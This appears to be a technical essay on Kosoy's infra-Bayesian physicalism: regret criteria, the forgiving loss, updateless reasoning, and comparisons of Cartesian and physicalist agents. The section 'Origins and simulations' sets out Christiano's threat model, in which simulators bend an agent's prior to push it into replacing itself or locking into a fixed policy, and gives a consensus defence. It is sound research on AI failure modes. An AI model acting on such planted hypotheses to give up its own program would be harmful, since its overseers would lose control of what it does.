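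Demski worries more generally that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains strange possibilities. The agent might begin with even odds of being born on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such deals. It would then refuse them on Earth too, however much evidence it had that it lived there. Demski considers, without fully endorsing, a remedy called Eventual Learning, in which the agent remains updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each of them.

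In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and proposes that the agent be updateless about physics, relying on its prior, but learn about logic from experience.

Suppose the "coin" is a binary digit of √2, and the agent gets the offer once for each training time τ. If the predictor always uses the same digit, the Learner can compute it once τ is large enough. If that digit means tails, every further payment is a pure loss under the true hypothesis, so an agent with low regret has to stop paying. If each offer instead uses a new digit that the Learner can't yet compute, then under the hypothesis that the digits behave like fair coin tosses, paying is worth $4,950 per offer, so the agent should pay. Kosoy expects both results but doesn't prove them, and leaves open exactly what counts as a new coin. One suggestion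 is to change the coin every k rounds.

A real coin is different, because the agent never has to update its physical prior. If the prior gives heads and tails equal weight, the best program for the Controller pays every week forever, which is the result that made Demski uneasy. The lizards also keep their influence, since no amount of training lowers their weight in ξ. Kosoy believes that the criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, and leaves the proof to future work. Since the definition doesn't require learning about physics, such a result could cover only what the agent learns about mathematics. For everything else, the agent's designers would have to choose a prior without lizards in it.

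## The regret inequality, term by term

The criterion for the three-module agent is a single inequality that limits the total regret of the Learner, the module that trains, over all training times τ below some number N. The inequality and its definitions come from Kosoy. The examples are invented, and any result without a named source is deduced from the definitions.

Take a mathematical hypothesis Θ from the class ℋ, and write E_Θ[f] for the worst-case expected value of f under Θ ⋉ ξ, where ξ is the physical prior. Let μ* be the metapolicy under assessment. C(τ, π) is the set of counterpossibles (computational universes) consistent with a Learner that follows μ* at all shorter training times and the policy π at τ. If χ is 1 on this set and 0 elsewhere, the loss of π at training time τ is

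L_τ(π) = E_Θ[l(τ) χ_{C(τ, π)}].

Setting the loss to 0 outside C(τ, π) has the same effect as keeping only the contributions supported on it. The criterion is

Σ_{τ<N} F_τ ≤ Σ_{τ<N} [ min over π of L_τ(π) + e_τ ε(Θ, N) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| l(τ) | The loss at training time τ, a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on τ and on α, the manifest facts |
| F_τ | The "forgiving" loss of μ* at τ |
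| min over π of L_τ(π) | The least loss that any policy could achieve at τ, given that the Learner followed μ* at shorter training times |
| e_τ | The largest probability, under Θ ⋉ ξ, that the universe contains the agent |
| ε(Θ, N) | The allowance for regret, which must go to 0 as N grows |

If e_τ is always 1, dividing both sides by N shows that the average regret is at most ε(Θ, N). A metapolicy learns the class ℋ if it satisfies the inequality for every Θ in ℋ. Answers built into the Learner would cause large regret under hypotheses that make them wrong, so to meet this criterion the Learner has to respond to the Simulator's output.

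### The forgiving loss

The left-hand side does not use the plain loss L_τ(μ*(τ)), but

F_τ = min over π of [ L_τ(π) + d(π, μ*(τ)) ].

The score is the smallest value, over all policies π, of π's loss plus its distance d from the policy the Learner follows. A policy with a high loss can therefore have a low score if a very similar policy has a low loss.

For each possible way the Simulator could respond to commands, each policy gives a probability distribution over complete exchanges. Kosoy defines d as the largest total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over all these ways of responding. Small differences add up over an exchange. If one policy never makes a certain mistake and another makes it with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, their distance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

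Kosoy introduced the forgiving loss because a Learner often has to act at random, and acting at random helps only if the Learner can ignore very improbable results. Such results are hard to ignore in a large universe. Suppose a Learner sends the Controller a disastrous program with probability 0.001, and the universe contains 1,000 copies of the agent with independent random draws. The loss is 1 if any copy runs the program and 0 otherwise. The plain loss is then the probability that at least one copy runs it, 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. But a policy that never sends the program has a loss of 0 and a distance of only 0.001 from the Learner's actual policy, so the forgiving loss is about 0.001.

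F_τ never exceeds the plain loss, because π can be the Learner's own policy, which is at distance 0. Since distances are never negative, F_τ is also never below the least achievable loss, so regret in this sense is never negative. This regret is at most the distance between the Learner's policy and the best one.

Kosoy defends this leniency with Yudkowsky's fairness principle, which here means judging the agent by its decisions rather than by their probabilities. The argument is weaker when there really are many copies. If each of a million copies has a 0.0001 probability of error, disaster is practically certain, but the forgiving loss is at most 0.0001. The problem fades with training if the number of copies is fixed, since m copies multiply the probability of an error by at most m, but it persists if the number of copies grows faster than each copy's probability of error shrinks.

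### The weight for existence

An agent that probably doesn't exist can have low regret without doing anything well. Suppose it exists with probability 0.1 and its total regret is 0.01. Without the factor e_τ, an allowance ε of 0.01 would be enough. With the factor, the inequality requires 0.01 ≤ 0.1 × ε, so ε has to be at least 0.1, which is the agent's regret given that it exists. Kosoy notes that the criterion would still make sense without the factor but would be weaker.

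Kosoy defines existence using the manifest facts. The agent exists at τ in a universe with manifest facts α if, for at least one policy π, α contains no member of C(τ, π). This means the physical world rules out the agent following π. If nothing in the world depends on what the agent does, α contains a counterpossible for every policy, so the agent does not exist at τ.

This is also why l(τ) can't depend directly on the computational universe y. If the loss were 1 whenever the agent's program would output "left", even in a universe where the program never runs, the choice of policy would matter in universes where the agent doesn't exist. The allowance in those universes is 0, so the inequality would require perfect behaviour from the first training step.

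The formula is slightly broader than Kosoy's description, which is that at least one copy exists that followed μ* up to τ. If α shows that the Learner departed from μ* at some shorter training time, then α contains no member of C(τ, π) for any π. The agent then counts as existing at τ even if the universe never runs it with that much training. This can raise e_τ and so weaken the criterion. Requiring that α also permit at least one policy would exclude these cases.

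Because e_τ is the largest probability of existence, the factor also depends on which bridge transform is used to build the prior. A prior built with the original transform always allows a universe that runs the agent, so e_τ is 1 and the factor has no effect. The conservative transform avoids this. In the lamp example with t = 0.01, it gives the agent's existence a probability of 0.01. Taking the wrong action adds only 0.01 to the loss, but the allowance would have to be 1 to permit it.

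The two corrections don't combine perfectly, because the existence weight doesn't multiply the distance inside F_τ. Suppose the universe with 1,000 copies has probability 0.001, and the loss is 0 otherwise. The plain loss is then about 0.00063. Moving to the harmless policy would take 0.001, so the forgiving loss stays at 0.00063, and the inequality requires an allowance of 0.63. The Learner has to make its errors rare compared with the probability that it exists, so learning takes longer in universes where the agent is unlikely to exist.

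### Learning by random simulation

A Learner can satisfy the inequality by simulating programs. Suppose it has to choose between two programs for the Controller, with mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5 under the physical prior. It doesn't know which program has which mean loss, so it simulates both and sends the one with the lower average loss.

Each simulation starts from one of a million seeds and ends with a loss of 0 or 1. The seed is a number that fixes all the simulation's random choices. The hypothesis Θ fixes the two averages over all the seeds but not the result for any particular seed. At each step, the Learner draws a seed at random and runs both programs on it.

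Let Δ = 0.2 be the difference between the means. After τ steps, the Learner has τ independent differences between the two losses, each from −1 to 1, with a mean of Δ. It can choose wrongly only if their average is 0 or has the wrong sign. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits the probability of this to

exp(−τΔ²/2) = exp(−0.02τ).

A wrong choice adds 0.2 to the loss, so the regret at τ is at most 0.2 × exp(−0.02τ):

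| Training time τ | Largest probability of a wrong choice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

Over all training times, these bounds form a geometric series that sums to 0.2 / (1 − exp(−0.02)), or about 10.1. The average regret is therefore at most about 0.01 at N = 1,000 and 0.001 at N = 10,000.

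A smaller gap between the programs makes mistakes more likely, but each one adds less regret. For any gap Δ, the regret at τ is at most 0.61/√τ, the largest value that Δ exp(−τΔ²/2) can take. Summing this bound gives a total of roughly 1.2√N, or an average of about 0.012 at N = 10,000. The Cartesian bandit bounds also grow as √N.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are only two candidate programs, and one step is long enough to run both of them once.
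- The last symbol the Learner sends decides between them, so it can wait for all the results.
- The simulations are accurate draws from the physical prior, which has no Knightian uncertainty about the outcomes that matter here.
- The universe certainly contains exactly one copy of the agent.
- The hypothesis meets the coherence conditions.

### Why the draws must be random

Now suppose the Learner tests the seeds in numerical order. Kosoy calls the worst case Murphy, an imaginary adversary who picks the outcome the agent likes least among those the hypothesis allows. Murphy can give the better program a loss of 1 on the first 300,000 seeds and 0 on the rest, and the worse program a loss of 0 on the first 500,000 seeds and 1 on the rest. The averages over all million seeds are still 0.3 and 0.5, as the hypothesis requires.

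This one arrangement misleads the Learner at every training time below 800,000. After 400,000 seeds, for instance, the better program has failed 300,000 times and the worse one never. The regret is 0.2 at each of these training times, which adds up to 160,000, compared with about 10 for random draws. Any other fixed order has the same weakness, because Murphy can rearrange the results to match. With 200 random bits per simulation there would be 2²⁰⁰ seeds, and the Learner would never get through enough of them to notice its mistake. Random draws avoid the problem because Hoeffding's bound holds for every arrangement.

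If there are many copies of the agent, random draws bring back the problem that the forgiving loss is meant to solve. With 1,000 copies and a loss of 1 if any of them runs the worse program, the bound on regret at τ is the smaller of 1 and 1,000 × exp(−0.02τ). These bounds add up to about 395 over all τ, so the average still goes to 0. But if there are so many copies that every error with a positive probability happens somewhere, the plain loss is 1 at every τ, and only forgiveness could lower it.

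As defined, it doesn't do so here. Under this hypothesis, a few tests can have any results, so an error-free policy would have to send the better program whatever the tests show. The distance d allows for every way the Simulator could respond, including one where the worse program wins every test. In that case, the Learner's real policy would always send the worse program. The distance is therefore 1, and so is the forgiving loss.

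Forgiveness does work if the hypothesis fixes the result for every seed, because a policy can then draw seeds as the Learner does but avoid the few misleading samples. To make it work more generally, we could calculate d using only the responses the hypothesis allows. In this example, the distance would then be at most exp(−0.02τ).

### Each training time on its own

The least achievable loss at τ is the lowest loss the Learner could reach at τ, given that it followed μ* at all shorter training times. The inequality therefore tests only whether the Learner could have done better at τ itself. Kosoy made the criterion short-sighted to avoid traps in computational time.

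Such a trap could arise between agents with different amounts of training. Suppose an agent with τ = 1 has to guess a digit it has no time to compute, and a wrong guess raises the loss to 1 at every later training time. If the benchmark were the best metapolicy overall, a wrong guess would cause a regret of 1 forever. Under Kosoy's criterion, later agents and their benchmark both inherit the wrong guess, so only the regret at τ = 1 counts and the average regret is at most 1/N.

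Short-sightedness can also make the criterion require the worse of two metapolicies. Suppose that at each training time the agent may be careful, which adds 0.01 to its own loss, or careless, which adds 0.99 to the loss at the next training time. Agents that are always careful have a loss of 0.01, while agents that are always careless have a loss of 0.99 from τ = 1 on. But each careful agent could have avoided its loss of 0.01 by being careless, so the careful agents' average regret stays at 0.01 and they fail the criterion. The careless agents have no regret and pass. This matters only if the universe runs the agent with different training times and the results affect one another.

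The inequality also limits only a total, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular training time. A Learner could fail completely whenever τ is a power of two. There are 14 such times below 10,000, so these failures add at most 0.0014 to the average, and their contribution goes to 0 as N grows. Someone who trains an agent once, for 4,096 steps, would get a failure. Choosing τ at random would make this unlikely.

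### What the allowance must depend on

The allowance ε(Θ, N) has to go to 0 for each hypothesis Θ, but the rate may differ between hypotheses. Kosoy expects the allowance to depend on how long a description Θ needs and how much time it takes to run the programs most useful for testing Θ.

The sampling example illustrates the first. If there are 2ᵏ candidate programs instead of two, and every wrong one is worse by at least 0.2, the probability of a wrong choice can grow by a factor of up to 2ᵏ. To compensate, the Learner needs about 35 more rounds of tests per bit, or about 3,500 for k = 100. That number is modest, but each round has to test 2¹⁰⁰ programs, which no Simulator could do in one step, so a practical Learner would need a more efficient way to search.

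Running time matters even for a hypothesis with a short description. Suppose the choice between two programs depends on a calculation that takes 5,000 steps, and a wrong choice adds 0.2 to the loss. Until τ reaches 5,000, the Learner has to guess. Its guesses may add as much as 1,000 to total regret, an average of 0.1 at N = 10,000 and 0.001 at N = 1,000,000.

The criterion doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt, because no amount of training would be enough. Kosoy argues that a hypothesis giving a time by which such a program will finish is false, and that one giving no time takes infinitely long to learn, because the Learner can never know that it has waited long enough.

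### Predictors that respond to probabilities

A Learner's program returns exact probabilities, so a predictor in the universe can respond to the probabilities themselves. Kosoy conjectures that if the predictor's policy is a Lipschitz function of the agent's policy, the behaviour favoured by the forgiving loss converges, as the number of repetitions grows, to the best behaviour according to functional decision theory (FDT). The Lipschitz condition means that a change in the agent's policy changes the predictor's by at most a fixed multiple of that change. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes it, including inside the predictor.

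Take Newcomb's problem with a closed box that may contain 90 and a second box that always contains 10, and let the loss be 1 minus a hundredth of the gain. An agent takes only the closed box with probability 0.999. Here are two predictors it might face:

| The predictor fills the closed box | Plain loss | Forgiving loss |
|---|---|---|
| With the same probability that the agent takes only that box | 0.1008 | 0.1008 |
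| Only if that probability is exactly 1 | 0.9999 | 0.101 |

The second predictor isn't smooth. The agent always finds an empty box, but its forgiving loss is low because a policy only 0.001 away would always have found a full one.

One part of the conjecture is easy to prove. Suppose changing the policy by a distance d changes the plain loss by at most Kd, with K ≥ 1. Let π be the policy that gives the minimum in F_τ, and let d be its distance from the Learner's policy. The Learner's plain loss is at most L_τ(π) + Kd, so its plain regret is at most K times its forgiving regret. If the forgiving regret vanishes, the plain regret does too. But this doesn't show that the policy with the least worst-case loss is the one FDT recommends.

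Kosoy has a related theorem for disambiguative decision theory, a separate theory that takes the agent's policy as an input. In that theory, the worst case can be one in which the agent is treated as having a different policy, until some outcome distinguishes the two. The theorem covers "stable" problems, which have an FDT-optimal policy such that any other policy compatible with everything that can happen under it is also optimal. After enough repetitions of a stable problem, disambiguative decision theory and FDT agree.

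The transparent-box problem with a 99% accurate predictor shows why repetition helps. The world can respond to an agent that takes only the full box as if it always took both, but only while the box stays empty. Each round multiplies the weight of this possibility by 0.99, so less than 0.0001 remains after 1,000 rounds. With a perfect predictor, the box would stay empty every round and the weight would not shrink. Kosoy classes that problem as unstable. The theorem covers neither the forgiving loss nor a universe that may contain several copies of the agent, so it doesn't settle the conjecture.

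### Repeated logical coin flips

The other conjecture concerns the repeated counterfactual mugging from the previous section, with a binary digit of √2 as the coin. The agent is asked to pay $100 on tails and can gain $10,000 on heads, with one offer for each training time. Kosoy expects agents that satisfy the criterion to stop paying if every offer uses the same digit, but to keep paying if each offer uses a new one.

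The inequality gives a reason for the first half. Suppose that when the digit means heads, the predictor runs the agent on the request for money. Once the Learner can compute the digit, it can send a program that pays if the digit means heads and one that refuses if it means tails. Under the hypothesis that heads and tails are equally likely, this policy is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 per offer, while always paying is worth $4,950. An agent that keeps paying therefore has a regret of $50 per offer even under this hypothesis. If the digit takes T steps to compute, this reasoning applies to all but the first T offers, whose share of the total goes to 0.

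A reader commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests a similar rule, that the agent might stop paying on the day it would have worked out the digit anyway.

By the same calculation, a "new" coin has to be a digit the Learner can't yet compute. If each offer used a fresh digit that was easy to compute, the Learner would compute it every time and never pay on tails. The digits therefore have to become harder to compute at least as fast as the Learner gains training time. The Learner then has to choose without knowing the digit, and paying is worth $4,950 while refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor changes the digit every k offers and the Learner can compute it partway through those offers, the agent should pay until it knows the digit and then act on it.

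*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* compares limits of this kind to the assumption that there are no traps. An updateless agent may never learn if its actions in one possible world can affect another forever, just as an agent that may fall into a trap can't safely explore. Changing the coin regularly sets such a limit. Nobody has yet stated the exact condition under which the criterion leads to updateless behaviour, and Kosoy leaves it to further research.

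### What remains unproved

Kosoy states that an agent with ample computing resources can learn computable mathematics if it may ignore the side effects of its computations. No general theorem establishes this. Such a theorem would show which classes ℋ and priors ξ permit a metapolicy whose allowance goes to 0, and how fast. Appel and Kosoy have upper and lower bounds that nearly answer this question for Cartesian agents, but results for the new criterion cover only simple cases, such as the two programs above. A useful theorem would also have to limit the Learner's own computing time, since the inequality counts its messages but not the time it takes to produce them.

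Nobody has shown how the criterion relates to Cartesian regret. Corollary 4.3 translates each Cartesian law into a separate physicalist hypothesis. In the criterion, however, all the hypotheses in ℋ share one physical prior, so ξ has to include the different laws about the outside world. The criterion doesn't require low regret under each of these laws.

Training on a mixture of laws plausibly avoids this problem. Let ξ be a mixture of translated laws from a learnable class, in which the law W_i has weight w_i. Suppose training brings the Controller's program within δ of the least expected loss under ξ. If R is the average regret of the Bayes-optimal policy under ξ, the program's regret under W_i is at most (R + δ)/w_i. With R = δ = 0.001 and w_i = 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.2. Because the class is learnable, R goes to 0 as the agent's life in the outside world gets longer, and δ should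 go to 0 with more training, so the bound should also go to 0.

Turning this into a proof would require showing that δ goes to 0, which is the missing learnability theorem. It would also require a new version of Corollary 4.3, because the published one uses a different counterfactual and a loss that may depend on y as well as α.

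## What is gained and lost in moving between the two formulations

For a single causal law, a Cartesian agent and its physicalist counterpart have the same regret, so the translation alone doesn't make either a better learner. The case for the physicalist form rests on the prior, meaning which hypotheses are short enough for an agent to take seriously from the start. Kosoy told Filan that moving to physicalism mostly provides something similar to a better prior. Kosoy considers Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents good enough for a first study of uncertain calculations, opponents who can read an agent's source code, and agents that build smarter successors. Physicalism matters when the answer depends on the prior, as when an agent reasons about why it exists or about agents in other universes.

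### The cost of bridge rules

Under a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules in a Cartesian hypothesis about our universe probably take more bits than the laws of physics. This undermines the usual reason for a simplicity prior, which is that the world follows simple laws. It also leaves the agent with no initial reason to think it is a robot rather than a clump of dust in outer space, since specifying an interface with either takes about as many bits.

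Kosoy and Appel consider the reply that, with a universal prior, the extra bits needed for bridge rules lead to only a few more mistakes. Suppose an agent predicts one bit at a time, always choosing the value with more weight among the hypotheses that fit the data so far. Suppose also that the true hypothesis is deterministic and has weight 2⁻ᵏ. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 2⁻ᵐ is left after m mistakes. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so m can't exceed k. By this argument, 1,000 bits of bridge rules raise the limit by only 1,000 mistakes over the agent's lifetime.

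An agent that acts can lose much more than one that only predicts. For example, suppose an agent has to enter an n-digit password to get a reward and can try again whenever it is wrong. With binary digits there are 2ⁿ passwords, so the learning time is of order 2ⁿ. If all passwords are equally likely, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average for n = 20 and about 550 billion for n = 40. Each extra digit adds only one bit to the description but doubles the time. The limit on prediction mistakes still holds in this game, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find the password. An agent that predicts "rejected" every time is wrong only once, when it finally enters the right password.

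It isn't clear how far this applies to bridge rules. Imagine a robot with 20 wires, each connected in one of two ways, so that 20 bits of its bridge rules are unknown. If the robot's camera shows the effect of each wire separately, 20 tests are enough. If nothing visible happens until all 20 settings are right, the robot has to guess the whole combination, as in the password game. Real sensors and motors usually give the first kind of feedback. The password game proves that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of unknown bits, but it doesn't prove that this happens with bridge rules. Physicalism doesn't help with real passwords either, since a physicalist agent has just as many combinations to try.

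Kosoy and Appel also cite Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and plays the best arm for it. They say that the time needed to reach a given regret grows as the square of the entropy, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. In the best-known form of the bound, the time grows only linearly with entropy. Total regret over T rounds is at most √(½KHT), where K is the number of arms and H is the entropy of the agent's belief about which arm is best, so average regret is at most ε once T reaches KH/(2ε²). In linear bandits the dimension replaces K, so the time grows quadratically if dimension and entropy increase together. But this is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that Thompson sampling is ever this slow. H also measures only uncertainty about the best arm, so uncertainty about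 any part of a bridge rule that doesn't affect the choice of arm adds nothing to it.

Two further answers don't depend on these examples. A longer true hypothesis has more rivals, and testing them takes more computation. Also, an agent with a universal prior quickly discards hypotheses that predict badly, but it may take much longer to tell apart those that predict well. If one of the remaining rivals is wrong only on a rare and disastrous occasion, and its description is 500 bits shorter than that of the true hypothesis, the agent will consider it 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the truth until that occasion arrives.

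Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist agents should learn faster than Cartesian ones. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they say they have no improved regret bounds. A proof would need a class of universes in which every Cartesian learner incurs extra regret because of its bridge rules and some physicalist learner doesn't.

### The towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera and every pixel goes black. This event is very simple in terms of observations, so a Cartesian agent needs only a few extra bits to describe a world that follows ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, when the fine-structure constant (the strength of electromagnetism) changes. If the exception takes 10 bits, this hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation made before the towel is thrown can be evidence against it. Kosoy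 told Filan that a scientist would immediately discard such a hypothesis as crazy, because nothing in physics makes this camera special.

A physicalist hypothesis would have to pick out the camera, or the agent, from everything else in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the simplest exception of this kind adds about as many bits to the hypothesis as the agent's source code contains. For a program of 10,000 bits, that reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

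This estimate implies a drawback to the suggestion of measuring description length relative to the agent's source code. If referring to the agent's program takes almost no bits, "physics changes when this program receives black pixels" again takes only a few extra bits. An agent with such a prior would lose its protection in the towel example.

The same problem can arise with values. Kosoy and Appel considered an agent that cares about paperclips and needs each hypothesis to include a translation from physical states to paperclips. Events involving paperclips would then be simple to describe, so the agent would have to take seriously the possibility that the fine-structure constant doubles if all paperclips are red. This is one reason they define losses on computations. Doing so also allows agents with different sensors and motors to have the same loss function, whereas the losses of two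 such Cartesian agents are functions on different sets.

A physicalist hypothesis still isn't completely independent of the observer, because any mathematical fact the agent is certain of counts as manifest everywhere. Two agents with the same physics can therefore disagree about what the universe computes if only one of them has proved a particular theorem. Kosoy and Appel's partial answer is that an agent that has learned the theorem is part of the universe, so the theorem is now manifest in the agent's physical state, and anyone who knows that the agent is a rational physicalist has to agree. This doesn't cover universes without the agent, where its certainties still count as manifest.

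### Origins and simulations

A theory that explains why the agent exists has more influence on a physicalist agent than on a Cartesian one, which can change the agent's decision. Suppose two theories predict the same observations for any agent that exists. The first has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the agent a 0.9 probability of existing. The second has a prior weight of 0.99 and gives it a probability of 0.001. The theories recommend different actions, and the wrong action adds 1 to the loss of an agent that exists. A Cartesian agent compares the prior weights, 0.01 and 0.99, and follows the second theory. A physicalist agent multiplies each weight by the probability that it exists, compares 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 with 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and follows the first.

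Identical copies of the agent don't add to this influence. A theory with a trillion copies has no more influence on the decision than a theory with one, if the agent is certain to exist under both. A theory that describes a larger universe does have more influence if it makes the agent more likely to exist at all.

Bridge rules can also make a Cartesian agent believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy explained the argument, which is due to Paul Christiano, to Filan:

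1. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws want to influence ours, and they know that someone here is building a powerful agent.
2. They simulate what the agent would see and write the result into something that is easy to specify in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.
3. The agent considers the hypothesis that its observations come from those spins. The bridge rules for this are much shorter than those for a camera on Earth, so the hypothesis may be far more probable.
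4. At a moment of their choice, the simulators depart from reality. They might make the agent expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program and something terrible if it doesn't. By the time it discovers that this was false, it has already replaced itself.

Filan mentioned a version in which the agent expects terrible consequences if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never finds out whether they would happen.

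The following numbers are invented, but the difference for the Cartesian agent matches Kosoy's example of a saving of 100 bits:

| | Ordinary universe | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 200 bits | 250 bits |
| Bridge rules | 400 bits | 250 bits |
| Total for a Cartesian agent | 600 bits | 500 bits |
| Total for a physicalist agent | 200 bits | 250 bits |

The Cartesian agent considers the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the ordinary universe, while the physicalist agent considers it 2⁵⁰ times less probable. But if the simulators' laws and starting conditions took 10 fewer bits to describe than ours, the physicalist agent would also favour the simulation, by about a thousand to one.

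Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that such attacks remain possible. They claim that the false hypotheses no longer have an overwhelming advantage, so algorithms based on consensus should be able to defend against them. An agent might take an irreversible step only if all its reasonably probable hypotheses support it. This works when the odds favor the false hypotheses by a thousand to one, but at 2¹⁰⁰ to one the true hypothesis would be too improbable to be considered.

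Kosoy also conjectures an agreement theorem, under which physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, but nobody has proved it. Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each defines its hypotheses from its own point of view, so one may conclude that it is in a simulation while another that knows the same facts does not.

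### Why each kind of agent doubts the other's hypotheses

A selfish physicalist agent is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. We construct that prior by using the bridge transform to find, for each physicalist hypothesis, the histories on which the universe runs the agent's program, and treating these as what the agent may experience. The construction requires the agent's source code. If a universe contains several copies of the agent, it also requires the loss function, because the original theory scores a policy by the best-off copy.

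Solomonoff's prior is universal, which means that it gives every computable prior at least some fixed share of its weight. Kosoy and Appel argue that this share is too small to guarantee that AIXI, the ideal agent with this prior, does about as well as a physicalist agent. If the agent's source code takes k bits, the share is roughly 2⁻ᵏ, and a highly intelligent agent can't have very short code. AIXI itself is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so its share is zero.

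Translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones carries the same penalty, because a physicalist description of the boundary has to include the agent's program. Each agent therefore needs about k bits to specify something that the other's formulation already includes.

A Cartesian agent that only predicts would make at most about k extra mistakes before it reasoned like a physicalist, though an agent that acts might lose much more. If the universe really has no boundary around the agent, the physicalist agent is right to doubt that one exists, so its doubt is less harmful than the Cartesian agent's doubt that the boundary is absent.

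The penalty may be smaller in some cases. An intelligent agent with limited computing power needn't have long source code, although Kosoy and Appel suspect that a similar penalty could come from the number of states the translated environment needs. Kosoy also told Filan that a Cartesian agent with a computer might discover physicalism by itself. For example, if AIXI could use a computer that solves the halting problem, a short program on that computer would implement AIXI, and a hypothesis could refer to the program instead of to infinitely long code. Kosoy still sees advantages in starting as a physicalist. Even if some Cartesian agents become physicalists, anyone who wants to predict their behaviour has to understand the hypotheses they end up with.

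### What the physicalist form gives up

The original version restricts which losses an agent can have. Both versions can give wrong answers to problems with transparent boxes and predictors, and neither has a general regret bound. The theory also provides no way to count identical copies, so people who care about the number of identical lives would have to give up that preference to become physicalists.

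The agent also needs its own source code, and humans don't know theirs. Kosoy's answer depends on whether we use the theory as advice or as a description. A person who uses it as advice follows a procedure that obtains its own code by quining, and so in effect runs a physicalist agent in their head, with their own prior and values. When the theory is used as a description, an outside observer needs an agent's code to measure its physicalist intelligence, but the agent doesn't need to know the code itself.

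This answer is logically sound, but it changes who the agent is, because the procedure searches the universe for its own code rather than the person's brain. If the person gets tired and makes a mistake, what happens next is no longer a run of that code. There may also be several ways to write the self-referring program, and the different versions may recommend different actions. Kosoy sees a possible benefit in this, because in some puzzles where one updateless program does worse than an agent that considers only what its actions cause, a differently written updateless program might do as well as that agent.

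How much computation a physicalist agent needs is unknown. Kosoy told Filan that it depends on the prior, as for ordinary reinforcement learners. A Solomonoff prior makes the best policy uncomputable, a version with bounded resources makes it computable but only with an extremely large amount of computation, and a prior over small environments can make it easy to compute. A physicalist agent also has to calculate the bridge transform, and the definition gives no practical way to do this. With only ten programs that each output one bit, there are 1,024 computational universes and 1,024¹⁰²⁴ = 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ substitutions to check. Shortcuts exist in special cases, such as translated causal laws, but Kosoy and Appel leave the general complexity open.

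A further difficulty is defining the bridge transform for infinite sets of programs. Kosoy first thought this required only a notion of which computational universes are close to each other, but that approach ran into problems. In 2023, Kosoy proposed a richer structure called a profinite field space, which represents each computational universe as a list of separate outputs. It permits only transformations in which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones. The Cartesian theory needs no comparable structure to handle agents that live forever.

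### An agent that privileges someone else

Kosoy has also proposed an intermediate kind of agent, called transcartesian, which treats another agent, but not itself, as privileged. Kosoy has in mind an AI that acts for a human user. One motive is that humans may not be physicalists, since people took a long time to accept that Earth has no special place in the universe, and most reject the idea that running more computations can never be bad.

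A transcartesian hypothesis starts with a physicalist one, a joint belief about computational universes y and physical states x. It adds a map b that reads off the user's history of actions and observations, b(x), from the physical state. The user has source code G⁰, and the hypothesis may give weight to a pair (y, x) only if

G⁰_y(h) = a whenever b(x) begins with the history h followed by the action a.

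The user's recorded actions must be those that the user's program produces. The loss can then be any function of the user's history. Unlike the original physicalised loss, it can rank a short life above a long and miserable one. If the universe contains several copies of the user, b selects one history, so the loss no longer depends on whichever copy is best off. Kosoy also allows losses that depend on which computations run, but that dependence must still obey the monotonicity principle.

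This construction keeps the physicalist view of the universe from outside, in which the acting agent has no special status. It also keeps the Cartesian framework's unrestricted loss on experiences, along with the drawbacks of bridge rules, because b is itself a bridge rule. The agent can therefore come to believe that the user is in a simulation, even if a physicalist would find this unlikely. Kosoy doesn't see this as a disagreement between the agent and the user, since the user would find the same hypothesis convincing. But that assumes the user reasons with a similar simplicity prior. If the user dismissed the simulation as absurd, the agent would still act on its belief.

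### Learning when agents are copied

Another of Kosoy's proposals, anthropic reinforcement learning, keeps the Cartesian agent but lets the environment copy it. The agent becomes a population of robots that follow the same policy, and the question is what a randomly chosen robot will remember.

In Kosoy's simplest example, a robot is in state 0 or state 1 and has only one action. A robot in state 0 moves to state 1. A robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. The population starts with one robot in state 0, so after two steps half of the robots remember the states 0, 1, 0 and half remember 0, 1, 1. The second group then grows faster:

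| Step | Number of robots | Share whose history begins 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 |

No single probability for the history 0, 1, 0 is right at every step. In this example the share settles at about 0.38. Kosoy shows that an ordinary probabilistic hypothesis can describe the limit when there is only one action, there are finitely many states, and every state can be reached from every other.

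With several actions, this is no longer possible in general. Suppose action c puts each robot in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, action a doubles the robots in state 0, and action b doubles those in state 1. If 100 robots play c and then a, about 50 land in each state, and the 50 in state 0 become 100. Two-thirds of the resulting 150 robots remember that c led to state 0. If they play b instead of a, only one-third do. The apparent probability of an outcome depends on what the robots do afterwards, as in Newcomb's problem.

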